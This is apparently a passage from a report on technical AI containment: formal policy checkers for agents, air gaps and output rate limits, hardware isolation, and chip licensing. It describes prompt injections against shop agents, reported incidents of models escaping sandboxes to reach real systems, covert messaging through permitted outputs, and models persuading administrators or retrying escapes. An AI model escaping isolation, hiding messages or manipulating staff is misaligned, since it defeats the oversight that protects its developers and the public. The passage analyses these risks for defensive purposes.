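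Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, give detailed figures for what such a checker prevents and what it costs. They wrote policies in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. For each proposed call, LeanGuard works out which rules apply and allows the call only if

- at least one rule permits it,
- it meets every requirement,
- no prohibition applies, and
- every rule could be evaluated without an error.

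Under the last condition, missing information always leads to a refusal. The rules can also refer to earlier events, such as whether the agent looked up an order before changing it. LeanGuard takes its facts from the company's database and a record of earlier actions, never from what the agent says or reads. In one example, a tool's output contains a hidden instruction for a shop's agent to charge the price difference to an attacker's gift card without asking the customer. LeanGuard refuses the call because the customer hasn't confirmed it and the card isn't on the account.

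Sankar and colleagues proved that LeanGuard allows a call only if the policy does. So the agent cannot take an action the policy forbids, provided that LeanGuard's information is accurate and every consequential call goes through it. They tested it with five Qwen models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on simulated customer service and a separate benchmark of attacks.

| Result | No guard | LeanGuard with feedback |
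|---|---|---|
| Customer-service tasks completed | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| Direct prompt injections that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Indirect prompt injections that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Harmless tasks completed on the attack benchmark | 53.1% | 12.5% |

In customer service, the unguarded agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls, in about 2% of their conversations. With LeanGuard, they carried out none in 1,390 conversations. The claim that no forbidden call gets through comes from the proof, since the test alone could not rule out a violation rate as high as about 0.2%. The test mainly shows that the researchers connected the checker correctly.

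The small drop in completed tasks could be due to chance. "Feedback" means that LeanGuard's refusal identifies the rule the agent broke, so the agent can, for example, ask the customer to confirm and then try again. When the refusal didn't identify the rule, the agents completed 68.9% of the tasks, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance.

The guard reduced task completion much more on the attack benchmark, because the researchers gave the agents permission only to read data. The agents therefore failed most tasks that required changes, including harmless ones. In telecoms, where the harmless tasks rarely required changes, the agents completed about 75% of them with or without the guard, and the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. The 5.9% in the table is thus the result of a very strict policy, and a company that let its agents make ordinary changes would probably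 see more attacks succeed.

When calls are checked one at a time, an agent can also take a permitted step that it cannot undo and then find that the rules forbid every way of finishing the task. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the agent write a complete plan first. A verifier called Dafny then tries to prove that every call in the plan will be valid, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every route through it complies with the policy. In one example, the agent plans to cancel a flight booking if the customer made it within the past 24 hours. The verifier rejects this plan before the agent has done anything, because the policy also requires a check that none of the flights has already departed.

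The agent may depart from its plan, and some plans are only partly verified, so a monitor still checks each call. In 207 tasks with four language models, none of the agents broke the formal rules, whereas at most 93% of runs complied with the best alternative methods. The agents also completed 1.7 times as many tasks on average as with the best alternative, probably because they could use the plan to find another option when the monitor blocked a call. At least for routine procedures like these, formal checks can make an agent both safer and more useful.

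### Proofs and rules written by AI

Formal verification used to be too laborious for most software. Tegmark and Omohundro cite seL4, a small operating-system core that people verified with "gargantuan effort", and hope AI will reduce the work. OpenAI's GPT-f proved 56.5% of the theorems from one formal library in 2020, and a group at Meta reached 82.6% two years later. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a blog post defending the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, reports that the best score on another benchmark, miniF2F, rose from 26% to 63% in a single year. Those scores are now out of date, because AI systems have since solved open research problems by proving new theorems.

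This progress also matters for security. Frontier models can now find flaws in heavily used software, so defenders who patch flaws one by one are competing with attackers who have similar models. If AI could rewrite that software and prove that whole classes of flaws were absent, attackers would have much less to find. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest translating old programs into safer programming languages, with a proof that the new version behaves like the old one. The old program then supplies most of the specification, but a faithful translation would also preserve its mistakes, so the proof has to show separately that the new version has no security flaws of specified kinds.

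AI has helped less with deciding what to prove. Andrew Dickson, whose essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* is one of the main critiques, expected AI to be good at proving theorems but thought the greatest difficulties lie earlier, in modelling the world and writing the specification. The two systems for software agents partly support this view, since AI drafted the rules for both but people had to review them by hand. The review by He and colleagues covered each policy document clause by clause to make sure that every enforceable rule about changing data had a formal counterpart. This is manageable for a shop or an airline, and LeanGuard's policies for its three customer-service domains total only 583 lines. Nobody has a comparable document for everything a general-purpose agent should not do.

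Developers could also have AI write the rules, but then they would have to trust that AI. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* warns against full automation for this reason. It proposes that narrow AI systems suggest rules and look for surprising cases that a draft would allow, while people make the decisions. That seems sensible, although people approving thousands of lines of suggestions may not read them carefully.

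### When the world model is wrong

The most common objection is that a proof about a model of the world may not hold in the world itself. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers had a guarantee that its onboard software would run as designed, but not that the craft would land safely, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't make the software fail.

Defenders of the approach reply that a world model can be reliable without being precise. The model of the server room only needs a correct upper limit on how much a setting will warm the room, here 4°C, and engineers can choose a pessimistic figure. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a backup when they disagree. SOTERIA includes a similar check, and stops if a tool returns something that the tool's formal description rules out.

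How good does the model have to be? Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if it is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a system that the verifier has approved will meet its specification for *n* steps with probability at least

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

A system that makes a decision every five minutes, as in Google's data centres, makes about 105,000 decisions a year. If the model is wrong at most once in a million decisions, the chance of getting through a year without a violation is at least 90%. Guaranteeing the failure rate used in Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case, one in ten million per year, would require the model to be wrong at most about once in a trillion decisions.

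Nobody could establish that figure by watching a cooling system, so the problem of testing for very rare failures also applies here, but it is easier to deal with. Engineers can use well-established physics to calculate how much heat a room full of servers produces. The room doesn't change when a developer installs a new AI model, and it doesn't behave differently when it is being tested.

This advantage disappears when the model has to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour as a range of possibilities and requiring safety under every one of them. That would be sound, but people can do so many things that the verifier might approve almost nothing.

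### When harm is hard to define

"No harmful advice" is harder to formalise than "no warmer than 30°C", because whether advice is harmful depends on who receives it and what they do with it, and people disagree about borderline cases. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that developers often have to use a proxy, and that a proxy which normally tracks harm well may stop doing so when a capable system optimises against it. For example, a rule that an agent may not spend more than $1,000 in one payment still allows a hundred payments of $999.

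Defenders reply that a specification can mark certain states as off limits without expressing everything people value. Anyone can also read it and propose changes, whereas nobody can tell from a model's weights what it has learned to avoid. They accept that the approach is unsuitable for some jobs, and *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* doesn't consider it promising for chatbots because natural language is too open-ended.

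A virus has to enter human cells to infect anyone, so, according to the post, a DNA screening program could compare each protein in the virus with each protein on the surface of human cells and refuse any sequence that might let the virus in. Critics argue that nobody can predict whether a virus will be dangerous without simulating an entire human body, but this check would be much easier than that if the predictions about proteins were reliable. Because it errs on the side of caution, it would also block some useful gene therapies. It would still pass a virus that destroys crops, because the rule covers only human infection.

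### When the network is too large to verify

A frontier model has too many parameters for anyone to prove much about its behaviour as a whole. Tegmark and Omohundro agree that the inner workings of language models look "far too messy" for easy verification, and they expect that the most powerful programs people deploy will generally not be neural networks. Instead, AI would discover useful methods, and other tools would turn them into ordinary code with a proof attached. Companies would have to build and sell AI very differently from how they do now, and it is unclear how much of a frontier model's ability the converted code would keep.

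The other reply is more convincing. A checker that examines every action doesn't require any proof about the network that proposes them. LeanGuard, for example, works with Qwen models without analysing their parameters. But this approach provides no assurance about the model itself, so the guarantee doesn't apply if someone copies the model and runs it without the checker.

### What a valid proof can leave out

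LeanGuard checks tool calls, so it can't stop harm in the agent's written answer. Attacks of this kind still succeeded in 30.2% of guarded conversations in customer service and travel, compared with 41.0% without the guard. In the medical tests, an attacker could get the agent to give a false diagnosis or ignore an allergy without making a forbidden call. In the customer-service tests, a separate AI judge checked the guarded conversations against the full written policies and flagged 6.5% of them. Some of these flags were the judge's mistakes, but others involved requirements the formal rules didn't cover or customer confirmations the system had recorded wrongly.

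A capable model might also hide a message in its permitted outputs. If a task has 1,023 acceptable answers, a model that can also decline to answer has 1,024 options, so its choice can carry 10 bits to an accomplice or to another copy of itself. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The model can then only give that answer or decline, which carries at most one bit per task, though a thousand tasks could still carry a thousand bits. The approach works for some mathematical problems, but few practical tasks have exactly one correct answer.

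The proof also assumes that the hardware behaves as specified. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the chips. They propose verifying the hardware as well, and building it to detect tampering and erase its secret keys. Each added layer adds more physics to the world model, and more assumptions that could be wrong.

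A more capable proposer doesn't weaken a correct proof, but it is better at finding what the proof's assumptions miss: a route around the checker, a harmful sequence of permitted actions, or an effect that the world model leaves out. Isolating the proposer can make it harder to get around the checker, but preventing the other two depends on how well people understand the domain. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* therefore limits its claims to systems that can't discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. LeanGuard's largest model is far from that limit and well behind the frontier. LeanGuard's results show that the design works with weak models, but not how well it would withstand a strong model trying to evade it.

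### Jobs that suit the method now

The method gives real assurance today where every consequential action passes through one point, a sensor or database records the facts that the rules depend on, and a safe alternative is available. Payments, bookings and changes to customer records meet these conditions fairly well, because refusing an action is usually safe. So does much industrial equipment, if a simple controller can take over. Mathematics suits the method best, because the proof is the product and people only have to check that the theorem matches what they intended. Software with a clear specification suits it almost as well, although someone has to write the specification and keep it up to date.

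Advice, persuasion and open-ended research don't meet these conditions, and neither does much of the work companies buy frontier models for. A coding agent typically uses a command line, which lets it run almost any program, and a verifier cannot generally work out in advance what an arbitrary program will do. LeanGuard refuses general command-line calls. A developer could instead give the agent narrower tools, each with a formal description of its effects, but the agent would lose much of the flexibility that makes it useful for programming.

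## Physical isolation of the system

A coding agent that can run almost any program can also look for a way around its verifier, and the verifier can't check actions that bypass it. A developer who relies on a verifier therefore also has to control what the agent's computer can reach.

### Software walls and missing wires

Developers mostly isolate models with software. The model runs in a sandbox on a machine that is wired to other machines, and programs control which messages may pass. A firewall, for instance, checks the destination of each message and drops any that isn't on an approved list. This is cheap, and an engineer can change the list in minutes. But a firewall is a complicated program, and a flaw in it may let through a message it should block. Better hackers find more flaws, so the strength of software isolation depends on how well the model can hack.

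Physical isolation, such as an air gap, removes the communication channel. A model can't create a cable or a radio link by running commands, and its skill at finding software flaws doesn't help, because no program controls whether messages pass.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed that in July 2026, its models escaped their software isolation during testing and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not learn of the breach until about a week later, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

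According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company is removing outbound network access from its research clusters or restricting it to a short list of approved destinations. High-risk workloads are no longer allowed to reach the internet, directly or through another system. They must run inside virtual machines (programs that imitate a separate computer), behind two separate layers of network controls. OpenAI is also adding measures to stop these workloads from changing their own network boundaries. The company does not want any workload's security to depend on a single control. It had already tightened its infrastructure in July, which it said came "at the cost of research velocity".

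Most of these measures are still software. OpenAI has designed them on the assumption that a model may defeat any one of them, including through previously unknown flaws. That assumption is better than the one it replaced, but the design still relies on a model not defeating several measures at once.

In July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems. An outside company had mistakenly left internet access open in a test environment, so the models could reach the internet without finding a flaw. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the set-up of the environment itself. Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default. Anthropic also asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation, and to have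 the model try to escape first, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.

Confirming that a cable is missing is much easier than confirming that thousands of settings are correct, so physical isolation helps against careless people as well as capable models.

### Air gaps and one-way links

An air gap cuts a system's network connections, but its builders must also find the other ways data can get in or out. Training data and software updates still have to be brought in, usually on drives that people carry, and malicious software has spread on such drives. Computers also emit unintended signals. RAND (2024), a research organisation, cites a survey of fifteen years of attempts by states to cross air gaps, and laboratory work in which software made isolated computers leak data as radio waves or sound.

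The most detailed plan for doing this with frontier models is the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft from a nonprofit task force that includes security staff from frontier developers. Its central element is a network with no outside connections, in buildings with guarded entrances, radio shielding and filtered power. Within that network, the most sensitive models sit in "weight enclaves". Each enclave occupies a single site, runs only code that the company has tested and signed, and has a physical limit on how fast data can leave, meant to keep the weights inside even if every other measure fails.

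The network may still span several cities. Its sites would then exchange data over long-distance lines. Two devices in a row, from different suppliers, would encrypt the traffic so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose it. This is no longer a strict air gap, because the sites are connected and the security depends on the encryption devices. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such links can withstand attack by a determined state.

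A one-way link, or data diode, is a compromise between an air gap and an ordinary connection. It is typically an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a detector at the other, so no data can travel backwards. If the link points inwards, the developer can send in data and questions, but nothing can leave through it. If it points outwards, results can leave, but nobody outside can use the link to send the model instructions.

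A one-way link in either direction is not enough alone. An inward link stops the weights from leaving, but it also blocks the model's answers and still admits harmful data. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to screen incoming data in a separate area, because someone may have written it to corrupt a model, but they concede that the best current screening would not stop a sophisticated attacker. Developers who want to use the model also need an outward channel for its answers, and the most they can do is keep that channel narrow.

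### How long two terabytes take to leave

Weights are a good target for a limit on outgoing data because they are so large. The time they take to leave is

*time* = *size* ÷ *rate*.

Copying two terabytes (2 × 10¹² bytes) through a link that carries one megabyte (10⁶ bytes) a second takes two million seconds, or about 23 days. At 10 kilobytes a second, it takes 200 million seconds, or more than six years, by which time the stolen model would probably be obsolete.

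| What leaves | Size | At 1 megabyte per second | At 10 kilobytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 terabytes | 23 days | 6.3 years |
| Weights compressed to a quarter | 500 gigabytes | 5.8 days | 1.6 years |
| The text of a long book | 1 megabyte | 1 second | 100 seconds |
| A one-page message | 2 kilobytes | 0.002 seconds | 0.2 seconds |

The calculation holds only if the limit covers every route out of the building. Two terabytes fit on a pocket-sized drive, so a rate limit has to be combined with searches and a ban on personal devices. Engineers should also build the limit into hardware, because otherwise an intruder who controls the software can raise it.

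Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought such limits extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Both groups could be right about different systems. A research team that reads a model's answers needs very little bandwidth. A public service that sends 50 tokens a second to each of 10,000 simultaneous users, at about four bytes per token, sends out two megabytes a second. If a thief could hide stolen data in 1% of that traffic, stealing the two terabytes would take about three years. In a service a hundred times as busy, it would take about 12 days.

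### What a rate limit lets through

A rate limit protects only large amounts of data. Even on the slower link, the one-page message in the table takes a fifth of a second to send, and it could contain instructions for a weapon, a password, or an argument meant to persuade its reader.

Some of a company's most valuable secrets are also small. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, some of which a person can pass on in a brief conversation or pick up from a glimpse of a screen. A rival who learned them would still need computing power to train a model, but would not need to steal the model's weights.

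People also can't read everything that a safe-looking limit allows. A person reading 250 words a minute takes in about 25 bytes a second, so keeping up with 10 kilobytes a second would take 400 people reading without a break. A developer who wants people to check every message needs a limit far below the one that protects the weights.

### Security levels and what developers have reached

RAND proposed five security levels for model weights, each defined by the attackers it should stop. The table gives the measures most relevant to isolation. At the higher levels, RAND also calls for multiple independent layers, so that an attacker who gets through one still faces the rest.

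| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures that isolate the weights | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Limited access and basic encryption | None specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, never on laptops | None specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying hard | 2 |
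| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading states | Limits on output rate, enforced by hardware | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network | 8 |

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. Even its description of SL5 makes an exception for models in production, because customers reach them over the internet. Experts disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

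Developers' current levels are hard to determine because no company states its level publicly, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced a standard meant to keep people from obtaining the company's model weights illicitly, but that standard is part of Anthropic's own scale, not RAND's. In February 2026, Anthropic said that some of the protections it had envisaged for later models, such as high robustness against misuse by states, would probably be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve alone.

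In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic described individual security measures rather than an overall security level. Anthropic, for example, has reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights. Neither company described anything like the completely isolated network of SL5. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of a decision. They started with buildings and hardware because companies have to plan those years ahead. Official guidance is also at an early stage. The US standards agency NIST published the first public draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* in July 2026 (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026).

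These levels concern protection against thieves, but much of that protection would also keep a model from escaping. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider threat, and say that defences against states largely cover it. Their draft does not yet include measures specifically for misaligned models. The overlap seems real for the weights, because a model would have to move as much data as a spy would to get them out. The same defences help less against a model that can do harm through its ordinary answers.

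### A computer designed to hold a hostile model

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes hardware for this second problem. The design starts from the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines and controls what each one can reach. On an ordinary computer, the hypervisor and the software it confines take turns on the same processor. This can leave traces, such as small differences in timing, that the confined software can use to learn about the hypervisor. A capable model might use what it learns to plan an escape.

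Guillotine gives the supervisor and the model separate processor cores and separate memory, with no wires from the model's cores to the supervisor's memory. The supervisor can pause the model's cores, read their memory and switch them off. The model can reach a network, a disk or the specialised chips that do most of its calculations only through the supervisor, which can examine and record every request. The hardware also stops the model from adding to or changing its own program while it runs. Because the supervisor has so few jobs, Mickens and colleagues want engineers to prove its software correct, as others have done for seL4.

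The design has six levels of isolation. At the first, the model works normally through the supervised channels. At the second, the supervisor restricts or records more of what the model does. At the third, the supervisor cuts off every channel but leaves the power on so that people can investigate. The last three levels shut the system down, and the final two do so by destroying cables or equipment. The supervisor's software can tighten the isolation on its own but never loosen it.

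Seven human administrators control the rest by vote. Five must agree to loosen the isolation, but three are enough to tighten it. To get its isolation loosened, a model would have to persuade five of them. It would also need five to block a tightening, because any three of the others could order one. If it had an independent 10% chance of persuading each administrator, its chance of persuading at least five would be about one in 5,700. If instead the same argument would persuade either all of them or none, the chance would be 10%.

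Guillotine would put much of the control where a model can't reach it, which is the right aim. But it is a proposal in a short workshop paper, and the supervisor and the administrators act on reports from a misbehavior detector that Mickens and colleagues don't explain how to build. They expect the design to make models more expensive to run but don't estimate by how much. They suggest that regulators could require the design and reduce the legal liability of companies that use it.

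Existing chips offer only some of this protection. Thiergart and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on a protected area of the host computer's main processor to isolate their memory, and that manufacturers generally don't promise protection against physical attacks. New security features take years to reach a chip, so a developer that waits until a dangerous model arrives can't add them in time.

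### Does mathematics rule out containment?

Some computer scientists argue that no design could succeed. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which appeared in a journal in 2021, prove that no program can decide, for every possible program and input, whether running it will harm people. They build on Alan Turing's halting problem. Turing showed that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. The new proof goes as follows:

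1. Suppose that a perfect checker exists. Given any program and input, it always answers correctly whether running the program will harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*, and write a new program that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then does something harmful.
3. The new program reaches the harmful step only if *T* stops. It therefore harms people exactly when *T* stops on *I*.
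4. Give the new program to the checker. Its answer reveals whether *T* stops on *I*.
5. The checker would then solve the halting problem for every *T* and *I*, which Turing showed to be impossible. So no such checker exists.

Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever it would harm people and lets it act otherwise. They assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, and conclude that nobody can compute such a strategy.

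The proof is correct, but it rules out only a single method that works for every program, which is less than the title suggests. People can still prove things about particular programs, for example that a program which prints one word and ends will stop. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that a superintelligence applied to problems like epidemics or poverty could not be restricted in this way.

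The checker in the proof also has to block every harmful action and allow every harmless one. A guard that blocks everything is perfectly safe, though useless, so engineers can settle for one that sometimes blocks harmless actions, as the server-room verifier does.

The most important reply is that, to prove a particular machine is isolated, engineers have to show that its enclosure has no cable, radio link or other path by which data could leave. This is a claim about a building and its equipment, so they don't have to predict what the machine's program will do. The impossibility proof even relies on isolation, because step 3 works only if running *T* harms nobody, and Alfonseca and colleagues justify this by saying that *T* is cut off from the outside world.

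The theorem becomes relevant again when the model starts answering questions, because somebody then has to decide whether each answer is safe to release, and no procedure can get this right for every possible answer. Alfonseca and colleagues describe a choice between isolating the machine completely, which loses its benefits, and communicating with it, which always carries some risk.

### The people who read the answers

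A model behind a perfect air gap can still act through the people who read its output. It could give them harmful advice, write programs with hidden flaws, or persuade one of them to carry a storage drive out of the facility.

A developer can narrow this channel by restricting the form of the model's answers. If the model can only pick one of 16 options, each answer carries four bits, and a one-page message of 2 kilobytes would take 4,000 answers. This makes it hard to fit in a persuasive argument. But the restriction suits only questions whose possible answers people can list in advance, and the model can still cause harm by picking a bad option.

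The other approach is to protect the readers. Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of vetting for staff, with closer monitoring at the higher levels, and would require two people to authorise critical operations. They doubt that a private company can vet people well enough without help from a government. These measures come from long experience with human spies, who usually have to approach their targets one at a time and outside work. An isolated model would talk to every reader every day as part of the reader's job, and nobody knows how well vetting would work against that.

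Isolation also removes much of what customers pay for, because an agent that books travel or repairs a company's software needs to reach outside systems. It could hinder training too. The SL5 draft requires any transfer between enclaves that exceeds the bandwidth limit to go on encrypted drives, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. RAND's version of SL5 prioritizes security over availability to the point that engineers could not plug in an outside device to investigate an urgent fault.

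The best candidate for isolation is a model that a company uses for its own research, which is the main case Thiergart and colleagues have in mind. If AI comes to do most AI research, a model may be worth more to its developer for internal use than as a product, and a few researchers reading its results don't need a fast connection. But code written in isolation, or a new model trained with that code, will eventually run on a machine with an internet connection, where the air gap no longer protects anyone from what it does. Formal verification of the code could help at this point.

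### How much extra layers add

Since every barrier has some weakness, developers use several. Suppose that an escaping model has to get past three safeguards, each of which fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or one time in a thousand. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance of a common-cause failure, a single fault that defeats all three at once. The total becomes

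0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5.1%, which is 51 times as high. Five more safeguards of the same quality, making eight as in RAND's SL5, would bring it down only to about 5.0%. If the developer instead kept three safeguards and cut the chance of a common cause to 0.5%, the total would fall to about 0.6%.

A common cause might be an operating system that all the safeguards run on, an administrator who can switch them all off, or a mistaken belief that a test environment has no internet access. This is why the SL5 draft requires encryption devices from two suppliers, and why OpenAI wants its network controls in two separate places. Those controls could still share a flaw if the same team wrote both or if both contain the same copied code. Requiring a vote by seven people and leaving out a cable are much less likely to share a flaw.

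The calculation also covers only a single escape attempt. If a model can try again after each failure, with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance each time, it has a 63% chance of escaping within 1,000 attempts. Somebody has to notice the early failures and stop the model. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that developers locked their systems down quickly after the summer's incidents but have been slower to improve their ability to detect a loss of control.

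Failure rates can also change abruptly with the next model, as success rates did on Zero Energy, the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network. If a successor got through each software safeguard half the time instead of one time in ten, and the failures were independent, three software safeguards would all fail at once 12.5% of the time. Replacing one of them with an air gap that still failed only one time in ten, because its weak points were drives and building work, would lower that to 2.5%. The figure would be higher if the successor were also better at persuading the people who carry the drives.

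## Limits on chips, power and dangerous materials

An air gap protects people only from the system it isolates. A thief who copies a model's weights can run them elsewhere, and another company may never build an air gap. But every AI system needs chips and electricity, and one that does physical harm also needs a material or a machine to do it with. Governments and suppliers can restrict all of these without knowing anything about the model.

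### Controls built into the chip

Developers train frontier models on many thousands of specialised chips, which only a handful of companies make. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes using the chips themselves to enforce rules through hardware-enabled mechanisms. These are functions built into a chip or server that report or restrict how its owner uses it. CNAS points out that everyday devices already have similar functions. An iPhone, for instance, won't install unauthorised applications.

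The simplest mechanism is a location check, which relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal covers more than 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within *t* milliseconds is at most

150 × *t* kilometres

away. If it answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,500 kilometres and can't be in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* found that software alone could do this fairly cheaply. Real networks are slower than light, so Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, expect such a check to show little more than which country a chip is in. The chip also signs its reply with a secret key, and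 someone who extracted the key could have another computer answer instead.

A second mechanism limits how many chips can work together. Training a large model requires chips to exchange data constantly, so a chip that communicates at full speed only with a small, fixed group is of little use for this. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that policies could cap the number of connected chips where the risks justify it.

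The owner has physical access to the chip and may try to disable these functions. A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that someone has opened it, while a tamper-proof one responds automatically. Petrie and colleagues would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors all data entering and leaving the chip. This "guarantee processor" could certify that a company trained a model with less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing how the company trained it. It could also enforce rules, and could block the chip unless the owner installed a firmware update every few months. If someone broke in, the enclosure would erase the secret keys and could permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of this is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security.

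### One licence, from request to shutdown

An expiring licence comes closest to an off switch. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a version that existing chips might be able to run after an update to their firmware, the low-level software that controls them. A regulator signs each licence with a private key that it keeps secret. The chip stores the matching public key, which is enough to check a signature but not to forge one. One cycle goes like this:

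1. The chip starts up, confirms that its manufacturer signed the firmware, and looks in its memory for an unused licence.
2. If there is none, it refuses to compute. The owner sends the chip's identification number to the regulator, by email if the chip is on an isolated network.
3. If the regulator approves, it signs a small file containing the chip's number, a licence number and an allowance, such as 10¹⁵ clock cycles.
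4. The chip checks the signature, its own number, and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
5. It records the licence as used and starts work, while a meter counts down the remaining cycles.
6. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If the regulator has stopped issuing them, it stays off.

A chip that runs at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up this allowance in just under a week. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also considers a milder version, in which an unlicensed chip slows down instead of stopping.

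Petrie and colleagues consider an expiring licence the only reliable kind of remote off switch for a chip. The owner controls which messages reach the chip and could block a command to stop, whereas blocking messages to a licensed chip only prevents it from getting its next licence.

The switch works faster when licences are shorter, but the chip's memory limits how short they can be. To stop owners from reusing licences, the chip has to record each one in memory that nobody can rewrite, and Petrie estimates that only tens or hundreds of bits may be free. If each licence takes one bit, a chip with 100 free bits needs licences that last about 18 days each to run for five years. A regulator that decided to stop all such chips might wait 18 days for the last one to stop, or longer if owners had saved up licences. Petrie suggests having chips prove that they have used their old licences before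 the regulator issues more.

A licensed chip only has to count down to the end of its license. The regulator still has to notice any problem before the next renewal, and may depend on the developer's own tests to do so.

### What chips and laws do so far

Petrie reads NVIDIA's documentation as showing that the company's H100 chip already has the most important security features that a licence needs, although it may not have enough secure memory. But *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) notes that the mechanisms for enforcing limits remain largely policy proposals.

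Location tracking is more developed because of smuggling. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 interview with a researcher at Georgetown University's CSET, includes an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. CSET simulated over 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed location checks. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence tool lets customers monitor their chips and can indicate which country the chips are in. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), NVIDIA's chief executive told a Senate committee on December 3 that the company had deployed the tool to help detect and prevent smuggling, but that no company could stop smuggling alone.

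The Chip Security Act would require some form of verification for exported chips. The March 2026 text, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the government up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose between methods such as timed checks and periodic audits. Rehman objects that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move the evidence. The chip industry's association called the tracking rules "potentially infeasible", but Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

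Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that on December 3 the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. The package was not yet law, and even if it passes, it may not give anyone a way to turn chips off. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the bill, quotes a clause under which the act does not require a kill switch or any other mechanism that hinders a chip's functioning. A chip's location also does not reveal who is using it. For example, a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*.

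### Why a cap on computation is a loose limit on ability

Governments could also cap the number of operations a developer uses to train a model. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes hard caps on both training and running AI, written into law and built into chips. Such caps are attractive because a chip can count operations without anyone judging what the model can do.

A cap on operations limits ability only loosely, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, a cap of *C* operations will allow, after *t* years, what originally took

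*C* × *rᵗ* operations.

If the computation needed for a given level of performance falls threefold each year, a cap of 10²⁶ operations will after two years allow performance that first took 9 × 10²⁶. Measured rates are uncertain. In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the computation language models needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, the cap would after two years allow performance that first took 8 × 10²⁶ operations. Across the plausible range, that figure would be anywhere from about 3 × 10²⁶ to 28 × 10²⁶.

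Those data end in 2023, and the rate may be higher now. OpenAI's pretraining loss has recently been falling faster, which suggests a higher rate, although some of the acceleration may come from using more computation. If AI takes over more of AI research, a fixed cap will become less effective more quickly as models become more capable.

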